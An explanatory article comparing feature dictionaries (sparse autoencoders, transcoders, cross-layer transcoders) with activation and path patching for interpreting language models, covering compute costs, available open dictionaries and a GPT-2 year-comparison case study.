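# Feature dictionaries and direct causal methods in interpretability: when to use which

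## Two ways to explain what a language model computes

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe, in terms a person can follow, how a neural network computes its output. For language models, they have mostly used two approaches. Some train a feature dictionary, a large set of learned directions of which only a few are active at once, and use it to rewrite the model's internal activations in units that people can label. Others use a direct causal method, in which they change the model's own activations without first training a dictionary and measure the effect on the output.

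In a review of circuit research by people from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues sort the available tools by purpose. Unsupervised methods, including dictionaries, generate hypotheses by finding structure that nobody specified in advance, while supervised methods test existing hypotheses. This distinction is a good starting point but too simple a guide to choosing a method, because researchers routinely check dictionary findings by intervening on the model, and they can intervene on dictionary features just as they can on anything else inside it.

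### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The input text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds something. With $x$ for the stream at one position, a layer performs two additions:

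$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The terms $\text{attn}_h$ are the outputs of the attention heads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a head's basic job as moving information from one token position to another, and splits this into two separable parts: which earlier positions the head draws on, and what it carries over from them. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a nonlinear function to get the neuron's activation. The MLP then adds a weighted sum of all these activations to the stream.

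After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits get a higher probability of being the next token. Researchers often track the difference between two logits, such as those for "Paris" and "Rome", because it isolates the choice between two answers.

Every component contributes by addition, so the final vector is a sum of identifiable pieces. A researcher can therefore remove one piece, or replace it with another, and let the rest of the model run. Direct causal methods rely on this. Many of the pieces have no single meaning, which is the problem dictionaries address.

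### Superposition and the case for features

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text, which makes it a less natural unit to interpret than it looks. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Its activation on a given input gives little indication of which kind of text it is responding to.

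The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) defines as representing more features than there are dimensions. A feature here is roughly a property of the input that corresponds to a direction in activation space. An $n$-dimensional space can hold at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A network can use these extra directions if it tolerates some interference, meaning that an active feature looks like slight activity in other features whose directions partly overlap with its own.

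Elhage and colleagues showed the effect by training small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions spaced evenly in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces a value of about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and about −0.81 along each of the other two. A nonlinear function with a suitable threshold can remove both errors if few features are active at once.

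According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), a model is expected to have far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features. If real models are like this, it should be possible to recover the directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses this reasoning to look for a set of directions such that a sparse combination of them reconstructs each activation vector. Mathematicians already knew this problem as sparse dictionary learning.

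The demonstrations of superposition come from tiny networks and synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would generalise to real networks. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models with so little simultaneous activity that superposition could not occur, and the neurons still mixed meanings. They explain this using a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose there are four equally likely situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds to only one situation, the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it responds to two, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

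A more recent paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), weakens the case for dismissing neurons. It studies circuits, meaning subsets of a model's units proposed as the cause of a behaviour, for subject-verb agreement ("the parents are", "the parent is") in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Earlier comparisons set dictionary features against the MLP's output, where the individual coordinates have no special status. Arora and colleagues instead used the neuron activations one step before the output, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better way of scoring neurons, they found that about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the behaviour while everything else in the MLPs was held at its average value. This made neuron circuits as small as circuits built from SAE features. The result doesn't establish whether each of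 those neurons has one meaning, but it removes one standard argument for training a dictionary before doing anything else.

### Three kinds of dictionary

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the simplest kind. It takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model, computes how strongly each of its many features is present, and rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

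The left-hand formula is the encoder. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ belongs to one feature, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The right-hand formula is the decoder, in which each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so that $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus a few scaled directions. There are more features than dimensions, often many times more: for a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. Training minimises

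$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all feature activations times a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without a penalty the autoencoder could reproduce its input without disentangling anything, while too heavy a penalty discards information. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest activations.

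This loss has no term for what the model does with $x$ afterward. An SAE describes the representation at one point in the network, but not how the model computed it or how later layers use it.

A transcoder has the same architecture and a different target. It receives the input of an MLP layer and has to predict that layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train theirs with the loss

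$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the decoder's output. The transcoder thus stands in for a computation. In a blind comparison on one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable against 38 of 50 SAE features, so the change of target did not seem to cost any readability.

What it buys is a simple account of how features connect. Between an SAE feature before an MLP layer and another one after it lie thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the strength of the connection changes with every input. Between two transcoder features at the same token position, the direct contribution of feature $i$ in an earlier layer to feature $j$ in a later one is

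$$f_i(x)\;\cdot\;\left(d_i \cdot e_j\right)$$

with $d_i$ the decoder vector of the earlier feature and $e_j$ the encoder vector of the later one. Only the first factor depends on the input. The second is fixed once training ends, and a researcher can look it up without running the model on any text. (Connections that pass from one token to another also involve the attention heads, and the formula then has a further factor.)

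In the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced for this kind of analysis at Anthropic, a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ the output of that layer's MLP, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the reconstruction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

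$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU is a variant of ReLU that sets everything below a threshold to zero. The reconstruction at each layer adds up the decoder outputs of features from that layer and all earlier ones, so the reconstruction at layer 3 uses features from layers 1, 2 and 3. Each feature needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it contributes to. Training minimises the total reconstruction error across all layers plus a sparsity penalty. One cross-layer feature can then replace a chain of near-duplicate features in successive layers, which makes the resulting circuits much simpler.

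Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with transcoder features produces a replacement model. On a test set that left out easy predictions, the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original in about half of the cases. Even when the outputs match, the replacement model may compute them differently, so Ameisen and colleagues check their findings with interventions on the original model. The replacement model also keeps the original attention heads. The transcoder features describe only the MLP computations and don't explain why a head attends to one position rather than another.

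### Activation patching

The basic direct causal method is activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. The clean run. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores its internal activations.
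2. The altered run. The prompt is now "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
3. The patched run. The model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component, an attention head for instance, with the value stored in the clean run. All later layers compute with the new value.

If the third run moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries something that matters for the difference. To put a number on it, Zhang and Nanda use the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the altered one and 2.0 after patching. The two prompts are 4.0 apart, and the patch has recovered 3.0 of that:

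$$\frac{2.0 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{3.0}{4.0} = 75\%$$

The patch restores 75% of the effect, but some of that may come from earlier components. A component in a late layer uses the results of earlier ones, so patching it also restores their contributions. The percentages for different components can therefore add up to far more than 100.

The direction of copying also matters, because copying from the clean run to the altered run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from altered to clean tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows this with two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third needs both, restoring A alone in the altered run does not restore the behaviour, because B still has its altered value, but altering either one in the clean run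 breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, restoring one of them restores the behaviour, and altering only one has no effect.

Patching also detects only the parts of the model that respond to differences between the two prompts. The Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts are both English sentences about the location of a landmark, so patching won't reveal the parts that handle those shared facts. Researchers can choose exactly which fact to vary, but the result depends on the prompts they choose. Zhang and Nanda tested this dependence in GPT-2 XL, where earlier work had added random noise to the subject of the sentence and traced factual recall to a cluster of MLP layers. When they swapped in another subject instead, the effect no longer had a clear peak at those layers. The peak with noise was two to five times as high. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that ordinary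 text does not produce.

Attribution patching and path patching are variants of this procedure. Attribution patching estimates the effect of each patch instead of running the model separately for each one. The estimate is the change in an activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. According to *AtP* (2024), this method scores all components with two forward passes and one backward pass. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces the method's errors to curvature, which a linear estimate leaves out. Path patching, the subject of *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), lets the copied activation reach only one chosen downstream component, so the researcher tests a single connection rather than everything the source component influences.

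### Units and range of inputs

Explanations of what a language model computes vary independently in the units they use and the inputs they cover. The units can be the model's own components, such as heads and neurons, or learned features. The inputs can be a single prompt, a task with many prompts of the same form, or everything the model might process. Methods exist for every combination. People often present the decision as one between dictionaries and causal analysis, which conflates the choice of units with the choice of inputs.

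| Units | One prompt | One task | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own components | Activation patching on one pair of prompts, as in Zhang and Nanda's Eiffel Tower example | Path patching over many prompts of one form, as in the circuit of attention heads for completing "John gave a book to" | Direct analysis of the weights of attention heads, as in *A Mathematical Framework* by Elhage and colleagues |
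| Learned features | Attribution graph, by Ameisen and colleagues | Circuit of SAE features scored over a set of prompt pairs, as in the comparison by Arora and colleagues | Fixed weights between transcoder features, by Dunefsky and colleagues |

The attribution graph is the method most likely to cause confusion. For one prompt, it shows the linear effects that active features have on each other and on the output. It gives a causal explanation of which internal steps produced that output, but people group it with dictionaries because its features come from a trained dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues call such graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how the model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers, so the explanation is specific to one prompt even though the dictionary is general. Interventions can also act on dictionary features, not only on heads and neurons.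 Heimersheim and Nanda list SAE features among the things one can patch.

Wider coverage is harder to get in either row. The circuit that *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found for "John gave a book to" holds for sentences of that form in one model, GPT-2 small. A task may also have more than one circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for the same copying task from five Pythia models, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, but they worked on each other's inputs, and the paper reports no reliable sign that they computed different things.

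Explanations that cover all inputs at once are more limited. Elhage and colleagues obtained theirs from models with at most two layers and no MLPs. The fixed weights between transcoder features are available for larger models. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on some input. Patching on that one prompt cannot show whether English surnames would also have activated the later feature, but the weights show which other features could. However, Ameisen and colleagues found the corresponding weights of their CLT often less interpretable than a graph for a single prompt, because the weights also link features that have little to do with each other in practice.

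The best method for a given job depends on three criteria. The first is upfront cost, meaning the money and effort needed to produce a first explanation. Training a CLT takes a considerable amount of both, which Ameisen and colleagues expect to spread over its later uses. Patching requires no training, but each new question needs new runs. The second criterion is reuse, the extent to which work done for one question serves for another input, task or model.

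The last criterion is how well a method can test a specific hypothesis, and above all show that it is wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, in which researchers patch components one at a time to see which matter, from confirmatory patching, in which they disrupt everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Someone who thinks a certain head carries the landmark's identity can predict that patching it between the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts will shift the answer, and that patching it between English and Italian versions of the same prompt will not. Either prediction can fail, which would count against the hypothesis. The same test with a feature dictionary requires a feature for the landmark's identity, and training the dictionary is not guaranteed to produce one.

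## What each approach costs

Training a feature dictionary takes a lot of compute, but it only has to be done once, and each later question then takes little work. One training run yields thousands or millions of features. To find the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, a researcher gives the model that phrase, looks at which features respond most strongly and reads their labels. With a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a named concept, someone has to collect examples with and without the concept each time.

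Suppose a team has $n$ questions about a model. Training the dictionary costs $C_{\text{train}}$, and each question costs $c_{\text{dict}}$ with the dictionary or $c_{\text{direct}}$ without it. The dictionary is cheaper overall if

$$C_{\text{train}} + n\,c_{\text{dict}} < n\,c_{\text{direct}}, \quad\text{which means}\quad n > \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{direct}} - c_{\text{dict}}}$$

If a question costs as much with the dictionary as without it, no number of questions pays back the training.

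The argument also assumes that all $n$ questions concern the same model and that the model doesn't change in the meantime. Training fits a dictionary to the activations of one set of weights, but developers often fine-tune and replace their models. The dictionary must also contain the features that the questions call for. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025), a technical report on Google DeepMind's open dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, says that narrower SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, and lists the size of this gap as an open problem.

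Where the premises hold, one set of dictionaries can serve many purposes. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses the same SAEs to steer outputs, estimate how much benchmarks overlap, classify toxic text in several languages, and discourage a model from switching languages mid-answer during training.

### Training a dictionary

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute needed to train a CLT on two of Google's open models. For Gemma 2 2B, 2 million features and 1 billion training tokens would take $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), or about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia, at half its peak speed. For Gemma 2 9B, 5 million features and 3 billion tokens would take $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or about 3,844 H100-hours. The second estimate is 18 times the first. More features and tokens account for a factor of 7.5, and most of the rest comes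 from the larger model's longer activation vectors and additional layers.

Depth raises the price because a CLT feature needs a decoder vector for every layer it writes to. In a model with $L$ layers, a feature in the first layer needs $L$ of them and a feature in the last layer needs one. With $F$ features per layer, the total is

$$F\,\bigl(L + (L-1) + \dots + 1\bigr) = F\,\frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

For a model with $L$ layers and $F$ features per layer, a set of separate transcoders, one for each layer, has $FL$ decoder vectors. A cross-layer transcoder with the same number of features has $(L+1)/2$ times as many, which is 13.5 times as many for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B.

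The resulting CLTs are much larger than the models they describe. Assuming training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, the estimates imply a CLT of about 63 billion parameters for Gemma 2 2B, which itself has about 2.6 billion, and one of about 380 billion for the 9B model.

When Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with separate per-layer transcoders at equal training compute, CLTs did better on some metrics and about as well on others. A CLT reaches a given level of performance with far fewer features in total, which makes up for the extra compute each feature takes. The comparison covers only computation. In their setup, a CLT also needs more network bandwidth, by a factor equal to the number of layers in the model, because features stored on different GPUs contribute to the same outputs and the GPUs have to add up their partial results for every layer. Ameisen and colleagues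 accept that other groups may find per-layer transcoders easier to implement. They also expected graphs built from raw neurons, which need no training, to be useful, and Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) have since built some in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*.

Much of the computation in CLT training is avoidable. Only a small fraction of features is active on any token, but an ordinary matrix multiplication also processes the decoder vectors of the inactive ones, multiplying them by zero. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that skipping these could reduce the operations by a factor of up to half the number of layers, though they had not tried it.

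Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) implement this in *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training and analysing CLTs. Fetching individual decoder vectors adds overhead, so it beats ordinary multiplication only when few features are active. The threshold was about 20 active features for a dictionary with eight times as many features per layer as the residual stream has dimensions, and about 100 for one with 32 times as many. The library tracks the number of active features during training and switches methods once it falls far enough. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) gives a formula for the amount of computation in such a step. Its decoder term uses the number of active features per token instead of the total number of features, so a larger dictionary no longer increases the computation needed for decoding, though the encoder still has to compute every feature.

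Training a CLT also takes a lot of memory and storage. It uses the inputs and outputs of every MLP in the model, which fill about 20 terabytes for 300 million tokens of Llama 3.2 1B. CLT-Forge rounds these activations to eight bits and compresses them to about 4 terabytes, and the rounding introduces a reconstruction error of 12.5%. It also divides the features among GPUs, because a CLT for a model much larger than GPT-2 does not fit on one.

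With these measures, Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours. Because this was an actual run, it is a useful check on the earlier estimates. By the same arithmetic, the CLT has about 20 billion parameters, and one pass over 300 million tokens should take about 20 H100-hours at half of peak speed. The real run took almost seven times as long, even though it skipped some of the work. For a group without Anthropic's infrastructure, 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B is therefore best treated as a lower bound. Draye and colleagues still call CLTs expensive to train and analyse.

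McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind faced the same obstacles, and they also skipped inactive features and split the decoders across many devices. They initialized each CLT from transcoders already trained on the individual layers to save training time. They still found that models spanning several layers needed much more computing resources than single-layer ones, and they trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

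### What each further question costs

Once the dictionary exists, a researcher can investigate why the model gave a certain answer by computing an attribution graph for the prompt, which takes roughly one backward pass through the model per active feature. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per token position, so the full graph for a 50-token prompt needs about 5,000 backward passes. They sometimes reduce this number by starting from the output and following only the most influential features.

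The full graph is too large to read. Pruning with the default settings removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often still remain.

A researcher then has to work out what the remaining features mean. Features in early layers often respond to a particular word, and features in late layers often promote one, so these are easy to label. Features in the middle layers take more work: the researcher reads passages where the feature is active, checks which tokens it promotes and looks at the features it connects to. CLT-Forge automates part of this. It runs through about 10 million tokens, keeps the passages that activate each feature most strongly and has a language model write a description. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but found human labels more reliable.

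The researcher also has to group features that play the same role. In a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so they treated the three as one unit. None of the automatic grouping methods they tried covered all their needs. A feature's label can be reused when the feature appears in another prompt, but the grouping often can't, because the differences between the three features might matter in a prompt about computers. The researcher then has to intervene on the original model, choosing which layers to change and how strongly.

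Activation patching takes one forward pass for each site, meaning one component at one token position. Attribution patching replaces these with two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, but it introduces the approximation errors described earlier. Most of the work is preparing the prompts beforehand. The researcher needs pairs of prompts that differ in exactly one relevant respect, and the model has to answer both correctly. The tokens should also line up. If "Eiffel Tower" and "Colosseum" split into different numbers of tokens, the researcher has to match the positions by hand or choose another landmark.

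Direct methods identify which sites matter but not what they do, a limitation Ameisen and colleagues note for automated circuit discovery in general. The researcher has to propose a role for each component and design another contrast to test it. Studying a different behaviour requires new prompts and a new hypothesis, though the code can be reused. Direct methods take the least work for someone who already has a precise hypothesis, because they have done much of this work in advance. Someone with only a puzzling output may spend days finding a contrast that isolates anything, but can start reading a graph at once if a dictionary is available.

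### A break-even example

The difference in scale is easiest to see for one model. The following figures are arithmetic, not measurements. Suppose a study of Gemma 2 2B patches the residual stream at every layer and every position of 100 prompts, each 50 tokens long. A forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter and token:

$$2 \times (2.6 \times 10^{9}) \times 50 = 2.6 \times 10^{11} \text{ FLOP}$$

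There are 26 layers and 50 positions, so each prompt needs 1,300 patched runs and the whole study needs 130,000:

$$130{,}000 \times (2.6 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.4 \times 10^{16} \text{ FLOP}$$

Such a study takes just over a minute on one H100 at the speed Ameisen and colleagues assume. Their CLT for the same model requires $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, roughly as much compute as 11,000 of these studies.

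The estimate counts a complete forward pass for every patch. Reusing the results from the layers before the patched one would roughly halve the study's compute and double the ratio. The estimate also leaves out the unpatched runs, which add less than 1%, and the compute needed to use the CLT.

Other choices move the result by orders of magnitude:

- Attribution patching needs about three passes per prompt in place of 1,300, since a backward pass that computes no weight gradients costs about as much as a forward pass. The CLT then costs as much as almost 5 million studies.
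- If skipping inactive features reduced the CLT's training cost by the full factor of 13 that Ameisen and colleagues consider possible, the original figure of 11,000 would fall below 900.
- Patching single neurons is far more expensive than patching whole layers. With roughly 9,000 neurons in each of the 26 MLPs, patching every neuron at every position of the 100 prompts would take about $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, nearly the price of the CLT. At this level of detail, attribution patching is the only affordable direct method.

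The CLT doesn't save computation on later questions either. A full attribution graph for one 50-token prompt takes about 5,000 backward passes, or up to $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP. Patching every layer and position of the same prompt takes $3.4 \times 10^{14}$, about a quarter of that, though it gives less detail than a graph. In the formula, $c_{\text{dict}}$ is therefore larger than $c_{\text{direct}}$, and the computation spent on training is never recovered. If amortisation works for a CLT, it works by saving people's time.

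Researchers' time is expensive enough to reverse the conclusion. If an H100 rents for \$3 an hour and a researcher's hour costs \$60, the 210 H100-hours for Gemma 2 2B cost \$630, about as much as 10.5 hours of work. A dictionary that saved one hour per question would pay for itself on the eleventh question. For Gemma 2 9B, the bill is about \$11,500, and the dictionary would need to save some 190 hours. These estimates leave out the time needed to get the training to work, which could easily cost more than the GPUs on a first attempt. They also assume that the dictionary saves time, which is doubtful for a question that one well-chosen pair of prompts would settle.

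*Circuit Tracer Transcoders* (Hanna and Piotrowski) provides an open CLT for Gemma 2 2B with about 98,000 features per layer, or about 2.5 million across all 26 layers. It is slightly larger than the CLT in the example, and new users need compute only to run it, not to train it.

### Which dictionaries already exist

The most complete open collection is Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025), which covers every layer of all five Gemma 3 sizes, in both base and chat versions. According to a DeepMind statement in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. Few other groups could afford this, but anyone who downloads the collection avoids the expense.

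Smaller releases come from companies and individual researchers. BlueLightAI's *Qwen3 Cross-layer Transcoders* (2025) covers two small Qwen models, and *Qwen-3 Transcoders*, by the Hugging Face user mwhanna, provides per-layer transcoders for five sizes of the same family. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features and graphs, lists many more. *The Residual Stream*, also from Neuronpedia, announced an open CLT for Llama 3.2 1B. The table lists the main options for recent open models.

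| Model | Open dictionaries | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | CLT | Hanna and Piotrowski |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | SAEs and transcoders for every layer; CLTs for 270M and 1B only | McDougall and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CLT | Neuronpedia |
| Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B | CLTs | BlueLightAI |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer transcoders | mwhanna |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, seven models from 1.7B to 35B | SAEs for every layer | *Qwen-Scope* |
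| Gemma 4, Olmo 3, gpt-oss, Llama 3.3 70B | SAEs | Neuronpedia |

The kinds of dictionary that need more resources are available only for smaller models. SAEs exist for models with up to 70 billion parameters and per-layer transcoders for models with up to 27 billion, while the largest model with a CLT in the table is Gemma 2 2B. A researcher who wants to trace a multi-step computation in a larger open model can use per-layer transcoders and accept bigger graphs. In a test on one prompt with Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues needed more nodes with transcoders than with a CLT to account for the same share of the influence on the output.

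A free dictionary may also be poor. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders and describe those for Qwen3 4B as weak. The CLT for Qwen3 1.7B has 20,480 features per layer and about 573,000 in total, according to BlueLightAI. That total is less than a quarter of the number in the CLT for Gemma 2 2B. Researchers also can't count on the next generation of models getting the same treatment. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the DeepMind team wrote that it had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, and Neuronpedia credits the Gemma 4 SAEs on its list to David Chanin, not Google.

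Researchers whose model has no dictionary have to train one, and the compute required depends mostly on how many layers their question involves. A single SAE takes little compute. Each SAE that *Qwen-Scope* provides for Qwen3 1.7B has about 32,000 features on a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, or 134 million parameters. Training one on a billion tokens would take about $8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, and running the model to produce the activations would take another $3.4 \times 10^{18}$. The total is a little over two H100-hours at half of peak speed, about 1% of the estimate for the Gemma 2 2B CLT. One SAE might be enough to find out whether a concept is present in a given layer. Explaining how several layers compute an answer requires transcoders throughout the model or a CLT, which take correspondingly more compute.

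When a covered model is fine-tuned, its old dictionary can be trained further instead of being reused unchanged or replaced with one trained from scratch. McDougall and colleagues made the SAEs for the Gemma 3 chat models by starting from those for the base models and continuing the training on chat data. They report that this speeds up convergence and makes the two sets of features directly comparable. The same approach works for CLTs but takes more compute. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) fine-tuned one to compare models, using computing resources from the research group EleutherAI. Reusing the old dictionary unchanged requires no further training, but it only works if the features still describe the new model. A patching study needs no such adaptation. If the fine-tuned model still gives the expected answers to the prompts, repeating the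 example study of Gemma 2 2B would take another minute of GPU time, with the same prompts and code.

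## Comparing years in GPT-2: one mechanism found by three methods

Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small puts most of its probability on two-digit endings above 32. Three groups have studied how it does this, one with path patching, one with transcoders and one with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The model has only 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, so testing every component is practical.

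The direct study came first. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, built 10,000 sentences of this form from 120 nouns that can have a duration, such as "war" or "pilgrimage". They left out years such as 1700, which GPT-2 normally processes as one token, because the sentence supplies the first two digits separately. If YY stands for the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ for the probability of the ending $y$, their main measure is the probability difference:

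$$\sum_{y > \text{YY}} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y \le \text{YY}} p_y$$

The first measure equals 100% if all the probability is on valid endings and −100% if all of it is on invalid ones. GPT-2 averaged 81.7%. A model that always answered 99 would also score well, so Hanna and colleagues added a second measure, the probability of the year just after YY minus the probability of the year just before YY. GPT-2 averaged 6.0% on this measure, which shows that its output depends on the start year.

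### How path patching isolates a connection

For the altered prompt, Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to 01, giving "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". A component that receives this prompt will favour endings above 01, many of which are wrong for 1732, so the probability difference falls if the component matters.

Ordinary activation patching would show that MLP 10 matters, but not how its output reaches the answer. (Layers count from 0, so MLP 11 is the last.) Let $r$ be the residual stream that enters MLP 10 on the original prompt and $r'$ the same stream on the altered one. Leaving out the attention heads of the last layer, the final vector is

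$$r + M_{10}(r) + M_{11}\bigl(r + M_{10}(r)\bigr)$$

MLP 10 appears twice because its output contributes to the final vector both directly and through MLP 11. Activation patching replaces $M_{10}(r)$ with $M_{10}(r')$ in both places. Path patching replaces it in only one. To test the direct connection, the researcher computes

$$r + M_{10}(r') + M_{11}\bigl(r + M_{10}(r)\bigr)$$

and to test the connection through MLP 11,

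$$r + M_{10}(r) + M_{11}\bigl(r + M_{10}(r')\bigr)$$

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* extends this to any set of paths. The researcher expands the network's formula so that every path from input to output has its own copy of the input, then hypothesizes which paths matter. Those paths get the original prompt, and all others get the altered one. If the hypothesis is right, the output hardly changes, at least on the kind of prompt tested.

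This takes a few extra runs. *Interpretability in the Wild* introduced a version in which the researcher overwrites the sending head with its altered value, holds the other heads at their original values and records what the receiving component computes. The researcher then runs the original prompt again, overwriting only the receiver with the recorded value. This version recomputes the MLPs between the sender and the receiver, so a path through an MLP still counts as direct. Hanna and colleagues treated each MLP as a separate component, which was necessary because the MLPs do most of the computation in their task.

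### Working back from the output

Hanna and colleagues first patched the direct connection to the logits from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs, one at a time, at the last token position. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 (layer 9, head 1) had the largest effects. Since MLPs can't move information between positions, some other component has to bring the start year to the end of the sentence.

They therefore repeated the procedure one step further back. MLP 11 depended mostly on the three MLPs before it. To capture MLP 10's whole influence, they patched two paths at once, the direct one to the logits and the one through MLP 11. MLP 9 depended on MLP 8 and head 9.1, and MLP 8 depended on six heads in layers 5 to 8. The resulting circuit has four MLPs and seven heads.

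To find out what these components do, they used the logit lens, which multiplies each component's output by the matrix that turns the final vector into logits, showing which tokens the output promotes. The heads attend to the last two digits of the start year, and their output promotes that number more than any other token. MLPs 9 and 10 promote two-digit endings greater than that number. MLP 11 mainly promotes the first 50 or so years after the start, which fits events of limited length.

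MLP 8 shows no such pattern because it affects the logits mainly through the later MLPs. In path patching, altering its direct contribution to the logits reduced performance by 14%, while altering its contribution through the later MLPs reduced it by 39%. For MLP 10, the reductions were 56% for the direct contribution and 16% for the indirect one.

The neurons in MLP 10 compare years jointly. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so a single neuron can't boost year endings above 32 in one sentence and above 75 in another. The combined output of the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons roughly produces the right pattern, and that of the top 100 or 200 produces a sharper one.

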